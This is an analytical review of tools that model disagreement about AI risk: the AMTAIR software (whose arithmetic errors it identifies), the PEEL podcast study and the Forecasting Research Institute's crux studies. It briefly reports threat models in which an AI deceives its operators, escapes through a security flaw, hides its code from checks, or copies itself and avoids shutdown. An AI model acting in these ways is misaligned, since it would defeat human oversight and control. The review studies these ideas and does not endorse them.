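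The BayesDown excerpt from Carlsmith's argument in *AMTAIR* contains a bigger mistake. It puts the chance that humanity permanently loses power at 20.8 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 95 per cent if that happens and zero if it does not. The chance of catastrophe should then be

0.208 × 0.95 ≈ 0.198,

or about 20 per cent, but the excerpt has 5 per cent. The figure of 20.8 per cent is also the product of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40). The language model may have taken a result from halfway through his argument and attached it to a claim near the end.

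Even the lawn example has an error. The results table gives a probability of about 45 per cent that the sprinkler is running and about 32 per cent that the grass is wet. These two figures appear to be swapped.

Such errors could badly mislead a legislator. A law that halves the chance that humanity loses power would cut the risk of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points if that risk is 20 per cent today, but by only 2.5 if it is 5 per cent, which may not justify the law's cost. If someone takes today's risk from the label in the diagram but has the software recalculate the risk under the new law, the law seems to raise the risk from 5 to about 10 per cent. Meyer's printed code makes this mistake easy because it labels each claim with the stated probability rather than a calculated one. An error in one expert's model could also make her seem to disagree with a colleague about the size of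 the risk when they agree.

Simple checks would catch all three errors in the excerpt and the lawn example. According to Meyer, the probabilities of each variable's states in the lawn example add up to 1. They do, but this proves little, since other pairs, such as 5 and 95 per cent, also add up to 1. A better check is whether each overall probability lies between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities, as it must because it is a weighted average of them. The most reliable check is to recalculate every overall probability from the claims below it.

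| Stated probability | States add up to 100%? | Between lowest and highest conditional probability? | Recalculated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 5% | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Sprinkler runs, 45% | Yes | No, the highest is 40% | 32% |
| Grass is wet, 32% | Yes | Yes | 45% |

Meyer leaves finding and resolving such contradictions to a "future system". The software could also avoid many of them by asking fewer questions. It generated 18 different questions about the lawn, though seven answers are enough, and the extra answers made contradictions more likely. With human experts, the extra questions can be useful. If a witness estimates the overall risk at 5 per cent but her answers about the steps imply 20 per cent, the adviser can discuss the discrepancy with her.

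Checking the arithmetic would not reveal a missing condition or a reversed arrow. The software could run several times on each paper and mark the parts of the diagram that differ between runs. It could also link each number to the sentence it came from, so that anyone could see which numbers have no source.

### How far Meyer tested the software

In the *Preface*, Meyer explains that he worried his instructions and choice of texts had built his own intuitions into the software. He therefore asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who both had experience in formal logic, to turn two papers into outlines and probabilities by hand. One was Carlsmith's. The other, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, considers how near-term AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by fuelling arms races or damaging political decision-making.

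According to *AMTAIR*, the two people agreed almost perfectly about the structure of the second paper, but some of their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Meyer also reports that the software found the main steps of Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of the human readings. That test is easy to pass if two careful readers can differ by 30 points, and he doesn't say how many claims, arrows or numbers matched.

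The evidence for agreement about structure is also weaker than it sounds. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* prints two outlines of the second paper that differ only in spelling and quotation marks. Two people working separately would be unlikely to choose the same wording throughout, so these may be two versions of a single outline. The appendix also mentions differences in how the two people named the claims, but one of the two names in its example, "Corporate_Power", appears in neither outline.

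The thesis is also inconsistent about the software's speed. In *AMTAIR*, Meyer says the software processed the second paper in under two minutes, while each person needed four to six hours. In the appendix, he only predicts that it would take under two minutes.

Meyer leaves systematic testing for later, and several of his "findings" are expectations. Under the heading of results, he describes what an assessment "would likely reveal". The section "Red-Teaming Results" in the chapter *Discussion* lists deliberately difficult texts to try, such as contradictory or circular arguments, but reports no trials. The "empirical findings" in *Conclusion* include a pattern of agreement between experts that Meyer infers from theory. He does call his validation "preliminary" in the thesis's abstract.

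Meyer also says that a proper test would have five to ten experts model the same papers independently, and researchers would then compare the diagrams, the probabilities and the policy conclusions. The policy conclusions matter most to a legislator. If two readings of a paper both favour audits, their differences in detail matter little to her. Newer models have since overtaken the GPT-4 and Claude models he used, so a repeat might well go better, but someone would still have to do the comparison.

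For now, the software could give an adviser a first draft to correct. She might run it on her twelve reports and see in an afternoon which ones depend on the claim that auditors can detect dangerous behaviour. Meyer's best argument for using an imperfect tool is that people would usually have no diagram without it, because hardly anyone would draw one by hand.

### False precision and other objections

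Meyer answers several objections in *Discussion*. One is that giving exact probabilities for an unprecedented event makes a guess look like knowledge. He replies that the software can work with ranges instead of single numbers, and that each result holds only under the stated assumptions. Often a decision depends only on whether a probability is closer to 10 or 90 per cent, and the model can show where more precision would matter. He adds that experts who say "highly likely" are already reasoning with probabilities, and that writing the numbers down lets other people challenge them.

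The last point is convincing, but the reply about ranges describes only a plan. Every probability in the printed excerpts is a single number, and some have three decimal places. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* had already separated an expert's own uncertainty from the spread of opinion among experts, and the AMTAIR excerpts show neither. Writing the numbers down also helps less if nobody can tell whether an expert or a language model chose them, because a critic can ask Carlsmith to defend his 40 per cent but cannot ask anyone to defend a value the software filled in.

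Another objection is that the diagram may leave out connections between causes. Suppose a company's own tests and an outside audit each miss a dangerous ability 10 per cent of the time. Both miss it 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but may do so 10 per cent of the time if the auditors repeat the company's tests. In that case, a diagram with no link between the two would make the audit look far more useful than it is. Meyer suggests the standard remedies of adding the common cause to the diagram or calculating the result with and without the connection to see whether it matters. But software that extracts arguments from papers can find a common cause only if the author mentioned it, so someone who knows how audits work would have to look for the rest.

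Critics may also say that diagrams and equations give more influence to people who are comfortable with them and shut out everyone else. Meyer replies that the software keeps a plain description beside each number. Readers can start with the overall picture, click on a claim for details and rearrange the diagram. He argues that making experts' hidden assumptions visible helps outsiders take part. That may be true, but the chapter on the software describes no organised trial with legislators or members of the public. A trial might have shown whether the colours mislead readers. The software marks improbable claims in red and probable ones in green, so a nearly certain catastrophe would appear in bright green.

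Meyer is less persuasive on the objection that another team could make different design choices and get different diagrams. He says that if the diagrams are similar, the method is robust, and if they differ, the original text must be ambiguous. By that reasoning, no result could count against the method. Different diagrams might instead mean that the software is unreliable, which is how he interpreted his own first attempts.

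### Disagreements that remain

Meyer first thought that experts mostly fail to communicate and that a translation tool would bring them together, but he changed his mind. He writes in *Conclusion* that "even with perfect communication," deep disagreements about values, priorities and acceptable risks remain, and that tools can clarify these disagreements but not settle them.

This limits what even a flawless version of the software could do for the vote on audits. Two legislators might accept every probability in the network, agree that audits would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent, and still vote differently. One thinks that a reduction of one percentage point justifies almost any burden when so many lives are at stake. The other objects to imposing a definite burden today, partly on patients waiting for better medicines, in return for a small reduction in a speculative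 danger.

### Risk models from news reports

In other researchers' work on structured models of AI risk, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, step by step from the first hazard to the final harm. It aims to find where a specific measure could intervene. An adviser could use such a pathway to ask where an audit would fit and what would still have to go wrong afterward for the harm to occur.

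Software can also start from events instead of experts' arguments. In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) extract information from the OECD's archive of news reports about AI incidents. They use a fixed list of terms, drawn largely from the European Union's AI Act and a framework for climate risk. The terms describe the kind of AI system, its purpose, the people at risk, the hazard and what made those people vulnerable to it. They compared three small language models on 100 reports they had labelled by hand and chose the one with the best precision and explanations. The extracted information goes into ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities, so that a user can ask, for example, which hazards involve systems used in recruitment.

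The probabilities in this model are shares of news reports. Of the reports about facial recognition, 33 per cent fell into the "unacceptable" risk category, 17 per cent into "high", 17 per cent into "limited" and 33 per cent into "minimal". The first figure does not mean that a facial recognition system has a one-in-three chance of doing unacceptable harm. As few as six reports could produce these shares. Newspapers also prefer dramatic cases, and Fumagalli and colleagues name the reliability of the news sources as a threat to their results.

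Their paper reverses a conditional probability. The printed formula for the probability of a source given a target divides the number of reports that mention both by the number that mention the source, when it should divide by the number that mention the target. Suppose 100 reports mention poor training data, 20 mention unfairly rejected job applicants and 10 mention both. Half of the reports about rejected applicants mention poor training data, but the formula gives 10 per cent, which is the share of reports about poor training data that mention rejected applicants. A regulator who relied on the lower figure might tell auditors not to check the training data.

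A corrected version could still help decide what audits should cover. Auditors could see which hazards recur in recruitment or policing and test for those first. News reports cannot provide figures for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a legislator would still depend on what experts believe when deciding whether audits should cover one.

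## Sorting disagreements by kind: the PEEL study of podcast interviews

An adviser needs to know whether a disagreement is about facts or values, because more evidence can settle a factual disagreement, but one about values may need a compromise. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to distinguish the two by comparing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews typically last two to three hours. All three work at business schools and study conflict in organisations. They revised the paper heavily in September 2026, and the results here are from that revision unless stated otherwise.

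They call their method PEEL, short for "Premise Extraction using Ensemble of LLMs". The ensemble is a group of large language models (LLMs) that work on the same task. Like Meyer's software, PEEL breaks an argument into connected claims. It sorts the claims by kind and looks for the points where two speakers disagree, but unlike Meyer's software, it doesn't estimate how likely any claim is.

### Five kinds of premise

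PEEL divides premises into five kinds. The examples come from an invented witness who supports compulsory audits.

- A **definitional** premise fixes what a word covers: "An audit is an examination by people the developer does not control."
- A **factual** premise states what is or was the case: "Some developers release models that no outsider has tested."
- A **forecast** states what will happen, without explaining why: "Within two years, models will be able to plan serious cyberattacks."
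- A **causal** premise states that one thing produces, prevents or changes another: "Outside audits make developers fix dangerous faults."
- An **evaluative** premise states that something is good or bad, or matters more than something else: "Preventing attacks matters more than an early release."

Three operators connect the premises. Combination (+) joins premises that bear on the same point, implication (→) leads from premises to what follows from them, and evaluation (^) attaches a value judgement to a claim. Part of the witness's reasoning would look like this:

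```
forecast + causal → audits will prevent some attacks
audits will prevent some attacks ^ preventing attacks matters more than an early release
→ the law should require audits
```

The witness might never mention the last premise, because she thinks it obvious. Her conclusion still depends on it, since someone who cared more about early releases could accept her other premises and oppose the law. PEEL adds implicit premises like this one and marks them as unstated. This assumes that speakers try to be consistent, but not that they are sincere. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk that the models extracted, 76.0 per cent depended on at least one implicit premise.

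### From an interview to a comparison

At most stages, two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, do the same task independently. A third model compares their answers and makes the final decision. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The models divide each transcript by topic and summarise what the guest said.
2. From the summaries, they extract each conclusion and the chain of premises behind it.
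3. They assign each conclusion to between one and three topics and label it optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each.
4. Within a topic, they pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and ask whether one person could hold both. If not, the two conclusions contradict each other.
5. For each contradictory pair, they look for divergences, which are points where the premises conflict, and label each divergence by kind.
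6. They ask whether a divergence would disappear if the speakers settled an earlier one. If it would, it is a derivative divergence, and if not, it is a root.

The last step could save a legislator money, because evidence about a derivative divergence does not affect its root. But a root is not necessarily a crux, because someone with three independent reasons for optimism might give up one and remain optimistic.

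### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The models found 15 premises behind this conclusion. In several, he argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive gradually, so developers can add safeguards at each stage. He also expects many groups to build AI at once, which would let people use good systems against rogue ones. He points out that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them for decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety.

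The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In a chain of eight premises, he argues that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of errors for a century or more, and that a system able to rewrite itself could keep part of its code where nobody checks it. The models added one implicit premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of errors indefinitely.

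The models found seven disagreements between the two men and classed three as roots. The first is about forecasts. LeCun expects gradual, manageable progress, while Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves until nobody can control them. The second is causal, because LeCun thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones and Yampolskiy thinks the worst failures would leave no chance to recover. The third is a factual disagreement about whether history is a guide. LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but Yampolskiy denies that this record applies when the first failure can't be undone. The models classed the other four disagreements, such as whether developers can reliably build obedience into a system, as consequences of the one about forecasts. Truong and colleagues conclude that the dispute reduces to three questions that researchers could study.

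It is doubtful that the forecast is a root. Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still insist that no test can prove a self-modifying system safe, in which case the dispute about obedience would remain. A legislator who paid for a study of the speed of progress might then find that it changed neither man's advice on audits. The causal and factual roots may also be one disagreement, because both conflict with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance.

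The two men may also mean different things by "safe", although the models listed no definitional or evaluative divergence between them. A turbojet counts as safe even though an engine occasionally fails, while Yampolskiy wants a permanent guarantee. If an adviser banned the word, as Chalmers suggests, the two might agree that developers can make failures rarer but cannot rule them out. They would still have to argue about how rare failures must be when one could kill everyone, which is partly a question of values.

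### What kinds of disagreement the models found

Truong and colleagues compared opposing conclusions on human extinction, employment and human relationships. The relationships debate covers AI companions and the effect of AI on how people treat each other. The lower part of the table shows the share of root divergences of each kind. These shares are averaged over pairs, so a pair with one root divergence counts as much as a pair with several.

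| | Extinction | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that contradict each other | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal roots | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast roots | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual roots | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative roots | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitional roots | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |

In the extinction debate, facts make up 39 per cent of the speakers' premises but only 19 per cent of the roots of disagreement. Forecasts make up 11 per cent of the premises and 26 per cent of the roots. The guests cite many facts, but their disagreements more often begin with forecasts and causal claims.

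The extinction debate contains only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so each appears in many of the thousands of pairs, and one unusual speaker could affect a hundred comparisons. To allow for this, Truong and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of the conclusions, instead of the pairs, and recalculated the results for each sample. The excess of forecasts among the roots on extinction was between about 11 and 19 percentage points in 95 per cent of the samples.

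The result for values in the relationships debate is less certain. Evaluative premises make up 30 per cent of the roots in that debate but also 26 per cent of all its premises, and the difference could easily be chance with only 59 conclusions in the comparison. People may simply talk more about values when they talk about relationships.

In some pairs, the disagreement does concern values. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes an AI companion, says that 80 per cent of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objects to AI replacing human company. He does not dispute such measurements, and better data on users' moods would not address his objection.

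In the employment debate, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that automation will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action, which is a causal question, and about whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them is an emergency. A legislator who asked them to debate how many jobs will be lost would miss both disagreements.

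The abstract of the first version of *Why They Disagree*, on the website of the business school INSEAD, reports no significant disagreement about moral values, but that version compared opposed speakers only on extinction and employment. The choice of debates therefore affects how much conflict over values the method finds, so legislators should not assume that AI policy in general is free of such conflict.

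### Maps of the arguments

An adviser cannot read thousands of comparisons, so Truong and colleagues also had the models group the chains by mechanism, meaning the sequence of causes that a speaker describes. The result was 143 mechanisms across the three debates. The researchers then matched the two sides' mechanisms by hand and placed them under broader questions, of which there are five for extinction:

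- How quickly could AI gain decisive abilities?
- Can developers engineer an AI system's motives and keep control of it?
- Does the danger come from human misuse or from AI that acts on its own?
- Would advanced AI protect humanity or replace it?
- Is precaution premature or overdue?

Under the question about motives and control, for example, 12 speakers describe a superintelligence that pursues its own goals at humanity's expense. Five others argue that AI will not want to dominate anyone, because the drive to dominate comes from evolution, whereas people design AI. These counts show how common each argument is among the guests, not whether it is correct. An adviser could still use the five questions as a hearing agenda and put each one to every witness, including those who would prefer to discuss only one.

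The map also shows that people with different values can make similar predictions. Some optimists and some pessimists expect machines, which can hibernate and repair themselves, to outlast fragile human bodies. The optimists see this as a way to carry Earth's legacy into space, while the pessimists see it as reducing biological intelligence to a brief phase.

### Shared fears in different words

Only 4 per cent of the roots in the extinction debate are definitional, but the method would miss many cases in which experts talk past each other. The models summarise the interviews before comparing them, and a summary can remove differences in vocabulary. Speakers rarely define their terms, so a disagreement over what a word means may look like a dispute about facts. The models also pair only optimists with pessimists, so they never compare two pessimists who describe the same fear in different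 words.

The map of the extinction debate gives some evidence of shared fears. Eight speakers who reached optimistic conclusions argued that the danger comes from people who use AI for manipulation, surveillance or weapons, not from AI itself. Seven who reached pessimistic conclusions feared that a few states or companies would use AI to control whole populations. Truong and colleagues call this a partly shared concern. The two groups differ over whether misuse is the main danger or adds to the danger from AI that acts on its own, but both could support audits of how easily a model could be turned into a surveillance tool.

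The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" can hide such overlaps. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine said that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from overly capable systems. The models classed this conclusion as both optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. They gave mixed labels to 174 of the 1,047 conclusions that covered more than one topic. Both sides of the extinction map even include the argument that dramatic talk of a superintelligent AI distracts people from the harm AI already does.

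The authors' abbreviations could also confuse a reader. They shorten the debate about social relationships to "S-risk", which Yampolskiy used in his interview to mean the risk of extreme suffering.

An adviser also cannot infer agreement from low rates of contradiction. About three-quarters of the opposed pairs on relationships do not contradict each other, but many of these may concern different subjects. One speaker says that robots could look after old people when there are too few carers, and another warns that companies could exploit the trust of lonely users. Both may be right, and neither has said what they think of the other's point. A legislator might be able to act on both by funding care robots and restricting manipulation, but she would have to ask each speaker whether they support both measures. The rate of contradiction on extinction is high partly because conclusions about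 whether AI could wipe out humanity can more easily contradict each other.

Some of the contradictions are questionable too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted that holograms and digital objects would become as common as physical ones. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that machines designed to capture human intimacy could destroy the foundations of society if left unregulated. One person could easily believe both, yet the models classed the pair as contradictory. They also labelled the cause of the disagreement as factual, although one can hardly measure whether an AI system is a helpful colleague or a "weapon of mass destruction".

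### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

Truong and colleagues sort disagreements because different kinds call for different remedies. Drawing on earlier research, they recommend translation when people attach different labels to things, verification or research for facts and causes, and negotiation for values. Time settles some forecasts, but a legislator often has to vote before then, so she might ask each side what early sign it expects and by when. Applied to audits, the remedies could look like this:

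| Kind | A disagreement about audits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Does a review by the developer's own consultants count as an audit? | Translation: write out both meanings and use two terms in the bill |
| Factual | How many developers already let outsiders test their models? | Data: require them to report it |
| Forecast | Will models soon hide dangerous abilities from auditors? | Agree on a sign and a date, then check |
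| Causal | Do developers fix the faults that auditors find? | Tests: run a trial and compare audited with unaudited releases |
| Evaluative | Is a lower risk worth a later release? | Bargaining: trade concessions or find an option that serves both aims |

Bargaining over audits might produce a fixed deadline for the auditors, so that a developer knows how long a release can be delayed. Another approach, "moral reframing", presents a measure in terms of values the opponent already holds. For example, an adviser could tell an accelerationist that audits prevent the kind of accident that leads the public to demand a ban.

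The evidence for matching remedies to kinds of disagreement is limited. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) gave participants short descriptions of conflicts at work. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company considers opening a daycare centre. Employees may disagree about whether it would help parents, which is a causal question, or about whether helping parents is inclusive or unfair to colleagues without children, which is a moral one. Participants could tell the two sources of conflict apart. They expected moral conflicts to cause more hostility and be harder to resolve than causal ones, and they were most pessimistic when both were present. The study measured observers' expectations about fictional conflicts and did not test whether research ends real causal disputes or bargaining ends real moral ones.

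Showing people the source of a disagreement may even make it worse. Truong and colleagues cite an experiment by Guilbeault and others in which people who learned that an opponent thought differently from them became less open to the opponent's arguments. They suspect participants came to see the opponent as a member of a rival group. If so, an adviser might do better to show her diagnosis to the legislators first and to the witnesses later, one at a time.

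Some disagreements fit none of the five kinds. Marc Andreessen, the investor who wants faster AI development, dismisses arguments about extinction as untestable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a specific scenario in which an AI deceives its operators, escapes through a security flaw and improves itself unobserved. The models traced the dispute to a factual root and a causal one, but much of it is about what counts as evidence. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their five kinds do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about standards of evidence. More data would not help much unless both men first agreed on which results would count against their views.

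### How far the results can be trusted

The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts. In the first version of the study, academics and technology executives made up more than 60 per cent of the speakers on AI risk, people from public policy were underrepresented, and about 88 per cent of the speakers were men. The interviews go back to 2018, so some guests may have changed their minds since. Truong and colleagues accept that the sample is not random but argue that these guests influence what many people think. They also value having one interviewer, who puts similar questions to different guests. Those are good reasons to study the podcast, but a committee that hears from civil rights lawyers and hospital managers may face different disagreements.

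People may not say in public why they hold a view. An executive might oppose audits because of their cost but talk about innovation. Truong and colleagues claim only to describe the reasoning that people express. This matters less to a legislator than to a psychologist, because a legislator has to judge the arguments she hears. But a compromise that answers a witness's stated objection may not win the witness over.

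The implicit premises raise a more serious problem. In the first version, speakers left more than 90 per cent of the moral premises unstated, so the models supplied most of the values in the study. Truong and colleagues suggested that speakers omitted these premises because they considered them uncontroversial. But a model filling in a missing value will probably use one that nearly everyone accepts, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad, and two speakers given the same value will seem to agree. At least one guest did not share that default, and argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease because AI would let the universe go on doing something interesting.

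Language models may also be biased towards causal explanations. Truong and colleagues mention earlier research in which models identified the source of a conflict nearly as well as people but attributed it to causal beliefs too often. Causal divergences are the most common roots in two of the three debates, and some may be disagreements about values that the models misclassified.

Two human reviewers checked part of the work by extracting chains themselves from 30 randomly chosen summaries and then judging what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both reviewers were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they found arguments the models had missed. In June 2026, after improvements to the method, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and had minor objections to the other four. Neither found any invented content.

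This is a good result for the extraction step, but it has limits. The reviewers worked from summaries that a model had written, so they could not notice anything the summaries had left out or distorted. They used the same 30 summaries both times, so it is hard to know how well the method would work on new material. They also judged only the extraction of chains and did not check the comparisons that the main findings depend on.

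Truong and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other on the comparisons. All three agreed on whether two conclusions contradicted each other for 86 per cent of the pairs on extinction, 76 per cent on employment and 73 per cent on relationships. The first two models both found a given conflict between premises in roughly 70 to 74 per cent of cases, but they placed it at exactly the same point in the chains in only 55 to 60 per cent. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models with similar training can make the same mistake.

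The results also changed between the two versions of the paper. In the first version, the models extracted 12 premises from LeCun's interview and 31 from Yampolskiy's, and they named a single root, a factual disagreement about whether anyone can control advanced AI. The revised version has 15 premises for LeCun, 8 for Yampolskiy and three roots. Each man reached several conclusions in his interview, so the versions may partly cover different passages, and the revised method allows more than one root. Even so, an adviser would have looked for different evidence depending on which version she had read. The share of contradictory pairs on extinction fell from 96 per cent in the first version to 82 per cent in the second.

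Most importantly, the speakers in a pair were not answering each other. LeCun had no chance to say whether his point about turbojets holds for a system that can rewrite itself, and no one asked Yampolskiy whether he would accept less than a permanent guarantee. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a study together, would let them reply. But as Truong and colleagues point out, working from transcripts does not require access to the speakers.

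A legislator does have access to her witnesses, so an adviser could run the method on their written statements before a hearing and ask each witness whether they hold the implicit premises it finds. She would have to compare opposed views on audits herself, because Truong and colleagues did not compare opposed views on regulation. Their data contain 157 conclusions on regulation, standards and governance, and the models classed 65 of these as pessimistic and 38 as optimistic.

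## Bringing sceptics and worried experts together: the forecasting studies

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has tried to find out whether two people who disagree would move closer to agreement if they had weeks to talk. Interview transcripts cannot show this. FRI's participants were specialists and superforecasters. The superforecasters' record of accurate predictions comes mostly from political questions that were resolved within two years.

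FRI began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The tournament had four stages and gave participants four months for discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they had an incentive both to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much. Some readers objected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other, or that too few of the specialists could explain the case for worry.

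### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

FRI answered these objections with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). FRI recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10 per cent.

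The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

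The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a response that would have happened without the project.

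The groups also disagreed sharply when the question did not require human extinction. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32 per cent among the worried experts and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

### Scoring a crux

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour. Nearly all were about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

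Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks an event is 50 per cent likely, and her estimate would rise to 30 per cent if it happened and fall to 10 per cent if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent. He thinks the same event is 10 per cent likely, and his estimate would rise to 8 per cent if it happened. His estimate if it did not happen must be about 0.22 per cent, because 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 1.

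FRI's first score, the value of information, measures how much one person should expect to change her mind. It uses a logarithmic measure of the change from an old estimate p to a new one q:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With E for the event and C for catastrophe, the score is

P(E) × D(P(C | E), P(C)) + P(not E) × D(P(C | not E), P(C)).

An alarming event therefore scores low if it is very unlikely. To make the score easier to interpret, FRI divides it by the most that anyone with the same starting estimate could learn, which is the score for finding out whether the catastrophe itself will happen:

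−P(C) × log P(C) − P(not C) × log P(not C).

The example event has about 6.5 per cent of the maximum value for the worried expert and about 25 per cent for the sceptic.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they consider a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent. But the first change scores higher only after the score is divided by the maximum. Before the division, the second change scores nearly nine times higher.

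### When a gap can be expected to shrink

The second score, the value of discrimination, measures whether two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. In the example, the gap is 19 percentage points today. It grows to 30 − 8 = 22 points if the event happens and shrinks to 10 − 0.22 = 9.78 points if it does not.

To average these two gaps, FRI needs one probability for an event about which the two people disagree. It takes the geometric mean of their odds. The worried expert's odds are 1 to 1 and the sceptic's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The expected gap is

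0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 9.78 ≈ 12.8 points.

This is about a third less than today's gap. FRI's score uses the logarithmic measure in both directions, D(q, p) + D(p, q), instead of percentage points, and on that scale the disagreement falls by about 39 per cent. If the event happens, the gap grows in percentage points but shrinks on the logarithmic scale, because the worried expert's estimate is then less than four times the sceptic's, down from twenty times.

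The expected gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about how likely the event is. If both thought it 50 per cent likely, the sceptic's two estimates would have to average 1 per cent, for example 1.8 per cent if the event happened and 0.2 per cent if it did not. The gaps would then be 28.2 and 9.8 points, which average 19, the same as before.

The result is the same whatever probability the two people share for the event. Each person's two possible estimates average out to their present one, so the difference between the two people also averages out to the present difference. If the sceptic might end up more worried than the worried expert, the expected gap grows. For instance, suppose the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The worried expert would say 39 per cent if it happens and 1 per cent if it does not, while the sceptic would say 0 and 2 per cent. Their present estimates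 are then 20 and 1 per cent, a gap of 19 points, but the possible gaps of 39 points and 1 point average 20. On the logarithmic scale, too, the expected disagreement never shrinks if the two people share a probability for the event.

To find a question that could bring two witnesses together, an adviser should therefore look for an event that one of them expects and the other does not. If they agree about how likely the event is, learning whether it happens may still bring them closer, but they cannot expect it to.

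### What the cruxes explained

No single question with a deadline of 2030 explained much of the gap. The table shows each group's median probability and the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of one worried and one sceptical participant.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Worried | Sceptical | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% less |
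| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% less |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% less |
| The United States requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | No real change |
| World economic output grows by over 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% more |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% more |

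The best crux in the table concerns METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The median pair started 22.7 points apart, and Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of about 21.5 points once the answer is known. They seem to have applied the percentage fall on the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Averaging the pair's actual gaps gives about 21.7, so the best crux would be expected to narrow the gap by roughly one percentage point.

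Most of that point would come from METR finding no such abilities by 2030, which would lower the median worried participant's estimate to about 23 per cent. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Some worried participants thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be relieved that someone was testing carefully enough to notice.

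Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would affect their views. Outside auditors could provide such a demonstration or fail to find those abilities, so a legislator has a reason to support audits without accepting the worried group's forecast.

A law requiring testing had almost no effect on either group's median estimate, although the groups disagreed more about its likelihood than about any other event in the table. They may still have thought testing was useful. FRI asked how worried people would be in a world where the law had passed, and a government might pass it because AI had become alarming. The law could reduce the danger, but its passage could also be a sign of greater danger, and the answers do not separate the two effects.

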